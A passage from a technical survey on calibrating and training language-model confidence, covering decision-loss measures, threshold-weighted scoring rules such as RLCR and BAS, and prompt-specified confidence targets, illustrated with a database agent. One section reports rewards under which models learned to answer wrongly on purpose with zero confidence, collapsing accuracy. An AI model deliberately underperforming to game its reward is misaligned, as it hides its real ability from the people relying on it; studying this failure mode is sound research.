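Nobody can estimate CDL reliably from a finite sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* describes a perfectly calibrated predictor whose confidence varies continuously between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, no two cases have exactly the same confidence, so the observed frequency at each confidence is a single outcome, either 0 or 1. Replacing the forecasts with these frequencies therefore means replacing them with the outcomes themselves. The CDL measured on the sample is at least 1/9, however large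 the sample, although the predictor's true CDL is zero.

The paper calls a measure actionable if it limits the payoff loss of every user, and testable if a sample gives a good estimate of it. The example shows that no measure can have both properties if users take each forecast exactly at face value. Researchers have found two ways around this. One restricts which reinterpretations count, and the other changes how people use the forecasts.

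Gopalan and colleagues take the first approach. They measure what users could gain from a limited family of reinterpretations, and ask for which families this gain can be estimated. It can be estimated for order-preserving reinterpretations, which never reverse the order of two confidences, but not for reinterpretations that are only required to be smooth. An order-preserving function crosses a threshold at most once, while a smooth one can cross it any number of times, which lets it fit the noise in any sample. The theory also allows functions that cross each threshold a fixed number of times.

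This restriction matches standard recalibration methods such as isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which consider only order-preserving corrections. But a measure restricted this way can miss large losses when failures are more common at higher confidence, as in the household-task experiment.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* takes the second approach, having users round each forecast before acting on it. Its measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), randomly rounds each confidence up or down to a point on a grid, keeping the average the same, and then estimates the decision loss of the rounded forecasts, ignoring gaps smaller than the grid spacing. A finer grid reduces rounding error but leaves fewer cases at each point, so the method sets the spacing to balance rounding error against the measured loss. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the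 SCDL is α, a user who rounds in the same way can gain at most 4α by exchanging some actions for others afterwards.

The next table compares these measures. Cutoff calibration error is based on the largest discrepancy between forecasts and outcomes over any interval of confidence. Binned ECE is ordinary ECE after rounding the confidence values to a grid.

| Measure | Whose loss it limits | Data needed to cut estimation error tenfold |
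|---|---|---|
| CDL | Everyone who takes forecasts at face value | No amount is enough |
| Cutoff calibration error | Those users, but only compared with order-preserving reinterpretations | 100 times as much |
| Binned ECE | Everyone who rounds first | 1,000 times as much |
| SCDL | Everyone who rounds first | Slightly more than 100 times as much |

In the paper's experiments, SCDL varied least from sample to sample in most settings. When the best reinterpretation did not preserve order, SCDL still tracked users' losses, but the cutoff error did not.

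In their 2025 survey, Gopalan and Hu list four desirable properties of a measure of approximate calibration. It should preserve the guarantees for decision-makers, be efficient to estimate, change little when the forecasts change little, and extend beyond yes-or-no events. They knew of no measure with all four. SCDL has the first three if users round, but it covers only yes-or-no events.

A guarantee for every user also requires a lot of data. Database payoffs span 10 points, so an SCDL of α limits the loss to 40α points per change. To keep the loss to at most 0.1 points, α must be at most 0.0025. Estimating SCDL that precisely takes on the order of 160,000 cases, before constants and logarithmic factors. A team that cares only about its own threshold needs far fewer. If 95 percent of the changes it runs are right, the payoff per change has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and 475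 changes are enough to estimate the average payoff with a standard error of 0.1. To learn whether it also loses points by asking too often, the team must check whether the changes it referred to a person were right.

### Losses that are not linear

The original form of decision calibration relies on expected loss being linear in the forecast. This holds if the forecast gives a probability for every outcome, but it can fail if the forecast is a single expected quantity. Suppose an agent predicts an average of six minutes of downtime. That average is enough for the team if every minute is equally harmful. But if only outages longer than half an hour do real damage, the team also needs to know whether to expect six minutes every time or an hour one time in ten.

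*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends decision calibration to nonlinear losses. A forecaster can predict extra features of the outcome, such as whether an outage lasts more than half an hour, so that the loss is linear in those features. But covering a broad range of losses may require a huge or even infinite number of features. The paper proves that if users always choose the action with the lowest predicted loss, the number of samples needed to check decision calibration grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of features.

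The difficulty disappears if users respond more gradually, choosing better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing the best one. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of actions and the required accuracy, but not on the number of features. Under one such rule, the database agent would run a change about 45 percent of the time at confidence 0.88 and 55 percent of the time at 0.92. With a sharp threshold between those values, it would never run the change at 0.88 and always run it at 0.92. Tang and colleagues also give an algorithm that corrects an existing predictor for such users without increasing its squared error. But few teams would let chance decide whether to change a live database, so the guarantee does not directly cover an ordinary software gate.

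### From a measure to a training reward

These methods evaluate or correct an existing predictor. They do not provide a way to train a language model to produce more useful confidence. CDL is difficult to use as a reward because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each output, while CDL depends on a large collection of forecasts and on the worst task for that collection.

Hu and Wu use a known equivalence between decision tasks and proper scoring rules. The payoff of someone who trusts a forecast is a proper scoring rule for that forecast, and every proper scoring rule is the payoff from some decision task. A developer could therefore reward the database agent with its team's payoff, which is +1 or −9 if the agent's confidence is above 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The agent could never gain by misstating its probability, but this rule is not strictly proper, because confidence values of 0.3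 and 0.6 both earn 0. The agent would have no reason to distinguish between changes that warrant those two values, and the team would need it to do so if it later lowered its threshold to 0.5.

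## Training rewards weighted towards the thresholds that matter

A reward equal to the team's own payoff does not distinguish between confidence values on the same side of 0.9. One remedy is to reward the agent for the payoffs of many hypothetical users, each with a different threshold, and to choose how much weight each user gets. The Brier score is a reward of this kind that weights every threshold equally. A developer who knows that most users have thresholds near 0.9 could give those thresholds more weight.

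### A scoring rule as an average over users

Let c be the agent's stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the change is right and 0 if it is wrong. A user with threshold t runs the change if c is at least t, and then scores y − t. Otherwise the user asks a person and scores 0. At t = 0.9, running a right change scores 0.1 and running a wrong one scores −0.9. These are the database payoffs divided by 10.

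Now give each threshold a weight w(t) and add up the scores. Only users with thresholds up to c run the change, so the reward is

R(c, y) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t)(y − t) dt.

If every weight is 1, the integral is cy − c²/2. RLCR, the training method of Damani and colleagues, uses the reward y − (c − y)². Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the reward simplifies to 2cy − c², which is twice the equal-weight reward. Training with RLCR therefore amounts to training for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only a tenth of whom have thresholds above 0.9.

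The weight 1/(1 − t) grows as the threshold t approaches 1. With this weight, a right answer at confidence c scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). This is the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues proposed in *BAS* (2026) for evaluating language models. A wrong answer scores −1.40 at confidence 0.9, −3.62 at 0.99 and −5.91 at 0.999, while under RLCR it never scores below −1. The logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without bound near both 0 and 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out.

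Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of such threshold decisions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to work by Shuford and others in 1966. Later papers usually describe the decisions with losses instead of payoffs. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), for example, a user with threshold t loses 1 − t by passing up a right answer and t by acting on a wrong one. The loss and payoff versions differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

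### Choosing the weights

Whether thresholds get equal weight depends on how each user's payoff is scaled. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues also spread their thresholds evenly from 0 to 1, but they give every user 1 point for a right answer and subtract t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. This gives a user with a threshold of 0.9 ten times the stakes they have under the equal-weight reward above, and a user with a threshold of 0.99 a hundred times. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) spreads thresholds evenly too, but keeps the gap between a right and a wrong answer at 2 points for every user, which produces the RLCR reward.

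Multiplying all of one user's payoffs by a positive number changes how much that user counts in training, but not what the user should do. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold in the prompt and shrinks the rewards at high thresholds in this way to keep training stable.

When the developer knows the users, the weights follow from their payoffs. Suppose three database teams submit equal numbers of changes and lose 4, 9 and 19 points when a change is wrong. Their thresholds are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A team with penalty k has a payoff of (1 + k)(y − t) from running a change, so the weights are 5, 10 and 20. The sum of the three payoffs is a reward that rises in steps:

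| Stated confidence | Teams that run the change | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | One | 1 | −4 |
| 0.9 to just under 0.95 | Two | 2 | −13 |
| 0.95 or above | Three | 3 | −32 |

A developer who is unsure how much harm future mistakes will do can replace these steps with a smooth curve over the plausible thresholds. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes both versions, with separate spikes of weight for separate applications and a smooth weighting for a continuous range of them. A developer may instead be unsure which cases the system will be used on. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) keeps the relative harm of the two kinds of error fixed and averages over different data distributions, which suits a medical test that hospitals will use on different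 populations.

### What every positive weighting has in common

If the true probability of success is p, the expected reward changes with the stated confidence c at the rate w(c)(p − c), where w(c) is the weight at threshold c. With any positive weights, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and then falls, so the best confidence to report is p. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the general condition that a scoring rule is strictly proper if its weight is positive at almost every threshold. RLCR, BAS and any other positive weighting would therefore produce the same stated confidences in a model that could estimate p exactly and learn to report it.

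If all the weight is on 0.9, the reward amounts to the team's own payoff again. The agent could then state 1 for every change it should run and 0 for every other change, so the number would be a recommendation instead of a probability. Training could also stall, because if the agent's confidence is below 0.9 in every sampled answer, every answer gets a reward of 0 and the training algorithm has nothing to reinforce. A little weight on the other thresholds makes the true probability the only best report again, though the differences in reward may be too small for the model to learn from.

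The weights also affect how much the agent gains by making better changes. If it reports p honestly, its expected reward grows with p at a rate equal to the total weight on thresholds below p. If all the weight is on 0.9, raising a change's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 doesn't increase the expected reward, because the team asks a person either way. Under RLCR the rate is 2p, so any improvement increases the expected reward, but the same improvement increases it less for a change that will probably fail than for one that will probably succeed.

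Since the total weight below p cannot be negative, a reward built from threshold payoffs gives an agent no incentive to fail on purpose. Other rewards can, such as the negated Brier score alone, which is the RLCR reward without its 1 point for each right answer. Its highest value is 0, which a model can always get by deliberately answering wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues noticed a similar problem with the logarithmic score, which has no lower limit. They proved that a reward of 1 for correctness is not enough to offset it, but that a suitably scaled correctness reward is enough for any bounded proper scoring rule.

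### A model that can state only two values

Weighting matters when a model cannot report every probability accurately, because the weights determine which errors reduce the reward least. Suppose the database agent's changes fall into three groups of equal size, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95, but the agent can state only two different values. It has to state the same value for two of the groups, and the best value is their average success probability.

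It could merge the upper two groups and state 0.3 and 0.825, or merge the lower two and state 0.5 and 0.95. The table gives the average reward or payoff per change.

| | States 0.3 and 0.825 | States 0.5 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR reward | 0.484 | 0.468 |
| BAS | 0.363 | 0.369 |
| Payoff with penalty 9, threshold 0.9 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Payoff with penalty 1, threshold 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.300 |

RLCR gives more reward for merging the upper two groups than the lower two, because 0.7 and 0.95 are closer together than 0.3 and 0.7. After that merge, no change has a confidence of 0.9 or more, so the team asks about every change. It loses the half point it would have earned on each change in the safest group, which is a sixth of a point averaged over all changes. Recalibration cannot separate the merged groups.

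A developer can correct this by adding weight at 0.9. In this example, keeping the 0.95 group separate becomes the better choice once about a third of the total weight is at 0.9 and the rest is spread evenly. A team with a penalty of 1 would then do worse than under RLCR, because it could no longer tell the 0.7 group from the 0.3 group.

BAS also keeps the safest group separate, although it was not designed for a threshold of 0.9. The logarithmic score gives as much weight to thresholds near 0 as to those near 1, so it would merge the upper two groups, as RLCR does.

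The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a model rounds its confidence. Suppose a change has a 0.96 chance of success and the model may state only multiples of 0.1. The expected RLCR reward is higher for stating 1.0 than 0.9, because 1.0 is closer to 0.96. Under BAS the model should state 0.9, because a wrong answer at confidence 1.0 scores minus infinity. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the best report is the nearest permitted value either above or below the true probability, and which of the two is best depends on the reward's weights.

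A language model can write far more than two numbers, so the example exaggerates the limit on what it can state. A more realistic limit is what the model learns to distinguish. If it learns to tell hopeless changes from plausible ones, but not plausible changes from safe ones, its confidence will resemble the first column of the table. Extra weight near 0.9 increases the reward for learning the second distinction. How much this helps depends on how close the model already is to its limits, which cannot be determined from theory alone.

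### The Behavioral Alignment Score as a yardstick

BAS penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it. If the true probability is 0.8, stating 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.039, while stating 0.7 lowers it by 0.019. Under RLCR, either error lowers the expected score by 0.01.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues used BAS to evaluate twelve models, none of them among today's strongest, on factual questions from SimpleQA, medical questions from MedQA and competition mathematics from AIME. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE, 0.68 and 0.69, and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. Either model would have scored 0 by always stating a confidence of 0. All twelve models scored below 0 on SimpleQA, while the larger ones scored above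 0 on MedQA.

Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, and keeping the most probable one, raised its score on SimpleQA to −0.25. An order-preserving correction fitted on separate questions raised it to 0.02. The correction removed the harmful overconfidence, but the resulting confidence values were hardly more useful than a constant, because Llama would also have scored about 0.02 by always stating its overall accuracy of 19 percent.

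BAS emphasizes roughly the right thresholds for the database team but does not measure the team's payoff. It gives three to four times as much weight to thresholds from 0.95 to 0.999 as to those from 0.85 to 0.95. It also depends heavily on how many nines a model writes. A failure at confidence 0.999999 scores −12.8, which outweighs twelve right answers, whereas the team loses 9 points whether the agent stated 0.91 or 0.999999. In practice, BAS ranked models much as the logarithmic score did, because most of the models' errors were overconfident and both scores penalize such errors heavily.

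Researchers have also begun to use BAS for agents. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside ECE, Brier score and AUROC for agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Its method breaks the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims, estimates the probability of each from the record of the run, and multiplies the probabilities. The method had the highest BAS on all three benchmarks, one of which was software repair. The experiment used BAS only to compare estimators, not to train them.

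### Training with equal weights

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They removed none, one or both of the relevant passages from each question, so that the model would be unable to answer many of them reliably. They also trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, where ECE was 0.26 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.10 after RLCR.

The model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Leaving out this analysis raised ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the same analysis to the ordinarily trained model lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

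A separate model trained to judge the answers did almost as well as RLCR on familiar questions. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA. In mathematics its ECE matched RLCR's at 0.10, and it ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A short supervised warm-up before RLCR closed the AUROC gap, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent.

Damani and colleagues trained one such judge on the logarithmic score and another on the Brier score, in effect a small comparison of weightings. Neither weighting was consistently better on unfamiliar datasets. The logarithmic judge had the lower ECE after training on HotpotQA (0.24 against 0.33), and the Brier judge had the lower ECE after training on mathematics (0.27 against 0.33).

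### Training with other weightings

To compare weightings, Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with three rewards: a binary reward for correctness, the equal-weight reward, and a reward that weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), cut off near 0 and 1 to keep the weight finite. The last reward gives more weight to users who want an answer to everything and users who want only near-certain answers.

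They measured what they call the signal-to-noise gain. For each threshold, they counted the right and wrong answers with confidence above it, then averaged each count over all thresholds. The gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the right average to the wrong average, compared with the same ratio when the model answers everything.

| | Binary reward | Equal weights | More weight near 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
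| AIME 2024: calibration error | 0.223 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| AIME 2024: AUROC | 0.877 | 0.955 | 0.894 |
| AIME 2024: signal-to-noise gain | 0.205 | 1.153 | 1.320 |
| AIME 2025: calibration error | 0.301 | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| AIME 2025: AUROC | 0.886 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| AIME 2025: signal-to-noise gain | 0.213 | 1.097 | 1.352 |

Both confidence rewards were far better than the binary one. Equal weights gave better calibration and ranking, while extra weight at the extremes gave a higher signal-to-noise gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues conclude that weighting the extremes more heavily reduces errors most for users with strict requirements.

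There are two reasons to doubt that the weighting caused this difference. First, the researchers trained the equal-weight model with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, but trained the other model with GRPO because it was more stable for that model's reward. Second, on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, the model trained with the logarithmic weighting had a worse logarithmic loss than the equal-weight model, 0.722 against 0.527. The weighting should have improved that measure most if it had worked as intended.

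The signal-to-noise gain also differs from a payoff because it can rise when a model withholds many right answers, as long as it withholds a larger share of the wrong ones. A database team's payoff would fall by a point for each correct change that its agent referred to a person.

PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and this prediction can serve as a confidence estimate. The critic is trained to minimize squared error, which also weights all thresholds equally. On BeyondAIME, its calibration error was 0.061, compared with 0.177 for the equal-weight model's written confidence. On SimpleQA, which is far from the mathematics it was trained on, the critic's error was higher, at 0.665 compared with 0.459. In these tests, whether the confidence came from the critic or the written answer made more difference than the choice between the two weightings.

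### Failing on purpose, and leaning to one side

Tan and colleagues tested a wider range of rewards on three small models, with most of the runs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first prove that threshold-weighted rewards are the only rewards that never encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. These rewards can also include a fixed amount for each right answer and another for each wrong answer, as long as the amount for right answers is at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

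Doubling the Brier penalty in RLCR violates this condition. For a question the model has a 0.3 chance of getting right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0. Failing on purpose earns more whenever the chance of success is below one half. With a correctness reward plus the ordinary logarithmic score, it earns more whenever that chance is below about 0.65.

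The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the easiest and hardest parts of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, and of HotpotQA with some passages removed.

| Training reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| RLCR | 51.1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| RLCR with doubled Brier penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
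| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| BAS | 33.1 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 19.2 |

With the two unsafe rewards, accuracy on DeepMath collapsed completely. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as expected if the model fails on purpose where it is unlikely to succeed. Some answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The effect was much smaller on BigMath, another mathematics dataset, and shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its original size removed it.

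BAS satisfies the condition, but training with it gave much lower accuracy on DeepMath. This may be because BAS gives little reward for improving on hard problems. When the chance of success is 0.3, a small increase in that chance raises the expected reward by 0.36 times the increase under BAS, 0.6 times under RLCR, and the full amount under the correctness reward. On the easy DeepMath problems, a milder weighting towards high thresholds also had slightly lower accuracy (49.5 percent) than RLCR, which fits this explanation. But Tan and colleagues did not test the explanation, and BAS reduced accuracy only slightly on the other datasets.

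They also compared rewards that shift weight gradually from low to high thresholds. One of these gives thresholds near 0 five times the weight of those near 1, and another does the reverse. Putting more weight on high thresholds penalizes overstatement more, so a model that cannot match the true probability exactly should tend to state a lower one. Models trained with more weight on low thresholds did tend to be more overconfident, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many answers had an invalid format. On BigMath, training with RLCR and with BAS both gave good calibration, so the choice between equal weights and extra weight on high thresholds made little visible difference there.

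### The payoff at a known threshold

These experiments show that weighting can shift a model's errors, and that a badly built reward can ruin its accuracy. None of them measured the payoff of a known decision after training with a weighting chosen for that decision. RLCR used only equal weights. Wu, Liu and colleagues chose their second weighting to emphasize both extremes, and averaged the results over all thresholds. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy, general calibration and the tendency towards over- or underconfidence. In an experiment on agents, discussed in a later section, six forms of reward gave statistically indistinguishable results, so the reward's exact form may matter little.

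Researchers tend to train confidence with a general reward even when they know how their system will use that confidence. In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a small model's confidence supports its collaboration with a larger one. The reward penalizes the gap between the small model's stated confidence and the share of its sampled answers that are correct. It doesn't include the cost of using the large model or the loss from a wrong answer.

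A direct test would be to train the same model with the same algorithm twice, once with equal weights and once with extra weight near 0.9, and compare the points each earns on new database changes. The equal-weight model should also get a recalibration table and a threshold tuned on separate data, since those take much less compute than retraining. If 95 percent of the changes that each agent runs are right, the test would need about 7,500 changes from each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points per change at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing both agents on the same changes could reduce that number, but probably not to the 100 problems in BeyondAIME.

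## Training a model to act on a stated threshold

The rewards described so far train a model to report a number, which software or a person then compares with a threshold. A developer can instead train the model to make the choice itself. The database agent would either run the change or ask a person, and would not need to report a probability.

### A fixed penalty for mistakes

The simplest reward of this kind gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where the developer chooses the penalty λ. As in the database example, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the chance of being right, exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, this reward is the database team's own payoff. That payoff is a poor reward for stated confidence because it treats confidences of 0.3 and 0.6 alike, but this does no harm when the model doesn't report a number.

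*TruthRL* (2025) uses a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 0.5. It trains the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Under the usual reward for correctness alone, the model soon almost stopped abstaining. With the penalty, it kept abstaining on some questions. As training went on, it abstained less on questions it had some ability to answer, meaning those where at least one of the sampled responses was right.

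Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use the same kind of reward, which they call Reinforced Hesitation, and train separate models for different penalties. They first tested whether a warning in the prompt would be enough, but the frontier models of the time almost never abstained on school mathematics, medical questions or graduate-level science, even when the prompt described severe penalties. They also use abstention as a signal to other software, which can pass the question to a model with a different risk tolerance or ask the same model again. Asking again could be risky for the database team. If the software runs a change as soon as one of several attempts favors it, the agent will act on more of the changes it is unsure about, and the threshold from training will no longer hold.

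Training with a fixed penalty also fixes the agent's threshold. If the penalty for a wrong change later dropped from 9 to 2, the agent would still ask about changes with a 0.8 chance of being right. Unlike an agent that reports calibrated probabilities, it would need retraining.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common training objectives reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They propose explicit confidence targets, which are thresholds stated in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t. It explains that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

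p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive for any target t below 1, so answering raises the expected score exactly when p, the probability of being correct, exceeds t. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, and a target of 0.67 gives about 2. One model could therefore serve database teams that assign different penalties to wrong answers, if it learned to respond to the target.

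If a model follows this rule and judges its chances correctly, at least a fraction t of its answers will be right, because each answer has a chance above t of being right. But a model can reach that accuracy without following the rule. Suppose the database agent runs 100 changes, of which 80 are certain to be right and 20 each have only a 0.6 chance. On average 92 will be right, which meets a target of 0.9, but the team earns 20 points instead of the 80 it would have earned if the agent had asked about the uncertain changes.

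### Why the first attempt ignored the target

Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to train such a model before they turned to stated confidence. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, draws a random target between 0 and 1 for each training problem, puts it in the prompt and uses the reward above. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. The model abstained about equally often at every target. It abstained too much even at a target of 0, where a guess cannot lose points, and it still gave some wrong answers at a target of 1. They concluded that sampling targets across the whole range made the optimization too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy. Mohamadi and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that one model has too little capacity to handle every penalty at once.

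He and colleagues trace the failure to a detail of GRPO. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. The table shows the calculation for a group of eight responses, six right and two wrong.

| | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
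|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right and wrong answers | 1 and −1 | 1 and −9 |
| After subtracting the group average | +0.5 and −1.5 | +2.5 and −7.5 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +0.58 and −1.73 | +0.58 and −1.73 |

The division cancels the larger penalty. The same happens in every group with only two different rewards, because the advantages then depend only on how many responses got each reward.

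Suppose the target is 0.9, and one group of responses is half wrong answers and half abstentions, while another is half right answers and half abstentions. An abstention scores 9 points more than a wrong answer and 1 point less than a right one, so the first group should push the model towards abstaining nine times as hard as the second pushes it away. After the division, both groups push equally hard, as they would if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1.

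A group in which every response gets the same reward has advantages of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. The target affects training only through groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These groups were rare from the start and became rarer. He and colleagues doubled the group size to 16, which roughly doubled the computation needed to generate responses, but the model still did not distinguish between the targets.

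### A reward that keeps the target

The paper's own method, RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), leaves out the division. This exposes a second problem. The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, from 9 at a target of 0.9 to 99 at 0.99, so a few examples with high targets can dominate an update and make training unstable.

RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards at a given target by (1 − t)^b. A right answer earns (1 − t)^b, a wrong one loses t(1 − t)^(b − 1), and an abstention still earns 0. The expected reward from answering becomes (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (p − t), which for any b is positive exactly when p exceeds t. At a target of 0.9, the rewards for right and wrong answers are 1 and −9 when b is 0, and 0.1 and −0.9 when b is 1.

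During training, b rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the relative weights on the thresholds start as those of the Behavioral Alignment Score and end equal, as in RLCR. The large early penalties help the model learn to distinguish targets, and the smaller later ones keep training stable.

Experiments that changed parts of the method support this account, with some qualifications. When He and colleagues restored the division, abstention rates at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 became almost identical again. But the rates also stayed almost identical without the division when b was fixed at 1, even though fixing b at 1 doesn't change the best policy in theory. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 0.5, it took about 400 steps to distinguish them. The schedule for b made less difference to the final test results. Fixing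 b at 0 or 0.5 gave slightly better scores across the targets, while the schedule gave slightly higher accuracy when the model had to answer every question.

### How well the trained models follow the target

He and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked relevant passages. A tenth of the examples had a target of 0, and the rest had random targets up to 0.9. The prompt included the target but not the penalty. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, factual knowledge and science.

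As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. Models trained with the correctness reward, TruthRL or Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly responded to the target.

An accuracy of 81 percent is still well below the requested 90 percent. With a penalty of 9, a model that accurate would lose an average of 0.9 points per question it answered, so its users would do better if it always abstained. The shortfall came mostly from unfamiliar factual questions. Averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9, the smaller model's accuracy was at most 0.01 below the target on HotpotQA and on two of the three mathematics sets. It was 0.26 below on AA-Omniscience and 0.38 below on SimpleQA-Verified, which both test factual recall.

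The larger model's rate of abstention also changed sensibly with its ability. When He and colleagues gave it a context of 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000, its accuracy on AIME without abstention rose from 27 to 39 percent. On the mathematics problems used to monitor training, it abstained less often at high targets, as it should if more of its answers were likely to be right.

The most useful comparison is with RLCR, because a developer could instead use it to train a model to state its confidence and let software apply the threshold. For each target t, He and colleagues gave 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then averaged each method's score over the ten targets. With evenly spread targets, this score is essentially half the RLCR reward, so neither method is at an obvious disadvantage. The table shows the average over all test questions.

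| Training method | Score, 4B model | Score, 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| RLCR, with the threshold applied in software | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| RLEC, with the target in the prompt | 0.214 | 0.261 |

Training on the target worked better than stating a confidence (RLCR) for the larger model, but worse for the smaller one. Its advantage on the larger model came mainly from AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified, while RLCR was slightly ahead on the science sets and the harder mathematics. He and colleagues trained each model once per method, so differences of this size may be partly chance. They also did not recalibrate RLCR's confidence on separate data, which might have improved its score on unfamiliar questions.

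Another of the paper's measures is the average shortfall in accuracy below the target, which counts accuracy as zero at any target where the model answers nothing. For the smaller model, the shortfall was 0.013 for RLEC and 0.090 for RLCR. RLCR's shortfall was exactly 0.090 on four of the eight benchmarks, the figure a model would get if it met every target up to 0.8 and never stated a confidence of 0.9. A database team using such a model would ask about every change and earn 0, which is disappointing but better than running changes that are 81 percent reliable.

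RLEC offers finer control than RLCR. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in tenths, so no software threshold could separate cases between 0.8 and 0.9. On AIME problems, RLEC's abstention rate rose steadily as the target increased in steps of 0.01. It kept rising up to a target of 0.95, although the targets used in training went no higher than 0.90.

The drawback is that the user sees only an answer or an abstention. When the agent asks about a change, an administrator cannot tell whether the change had a 0.88 or a 0.1 chance of being right. She could repeat the request at several targets to find where the agent's decision changes, but the training does not ensure that it changes only once. He et al. use abstention rates at different targets to describe the model's confidence over many questions, and they do not assume that a single hidden confidence determines its decisions on each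 question.

### Do models act on the confidence they state?

None of this training would be necessary if a model could state its confidence and act on it when told the stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by telling models that they would earn 1 point for a right answer, earn 0 for abstaining and lose points for a mistake. They raised the penalty to as much as 100 points, where a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent confident. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard expert questions). The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, all since superseded.

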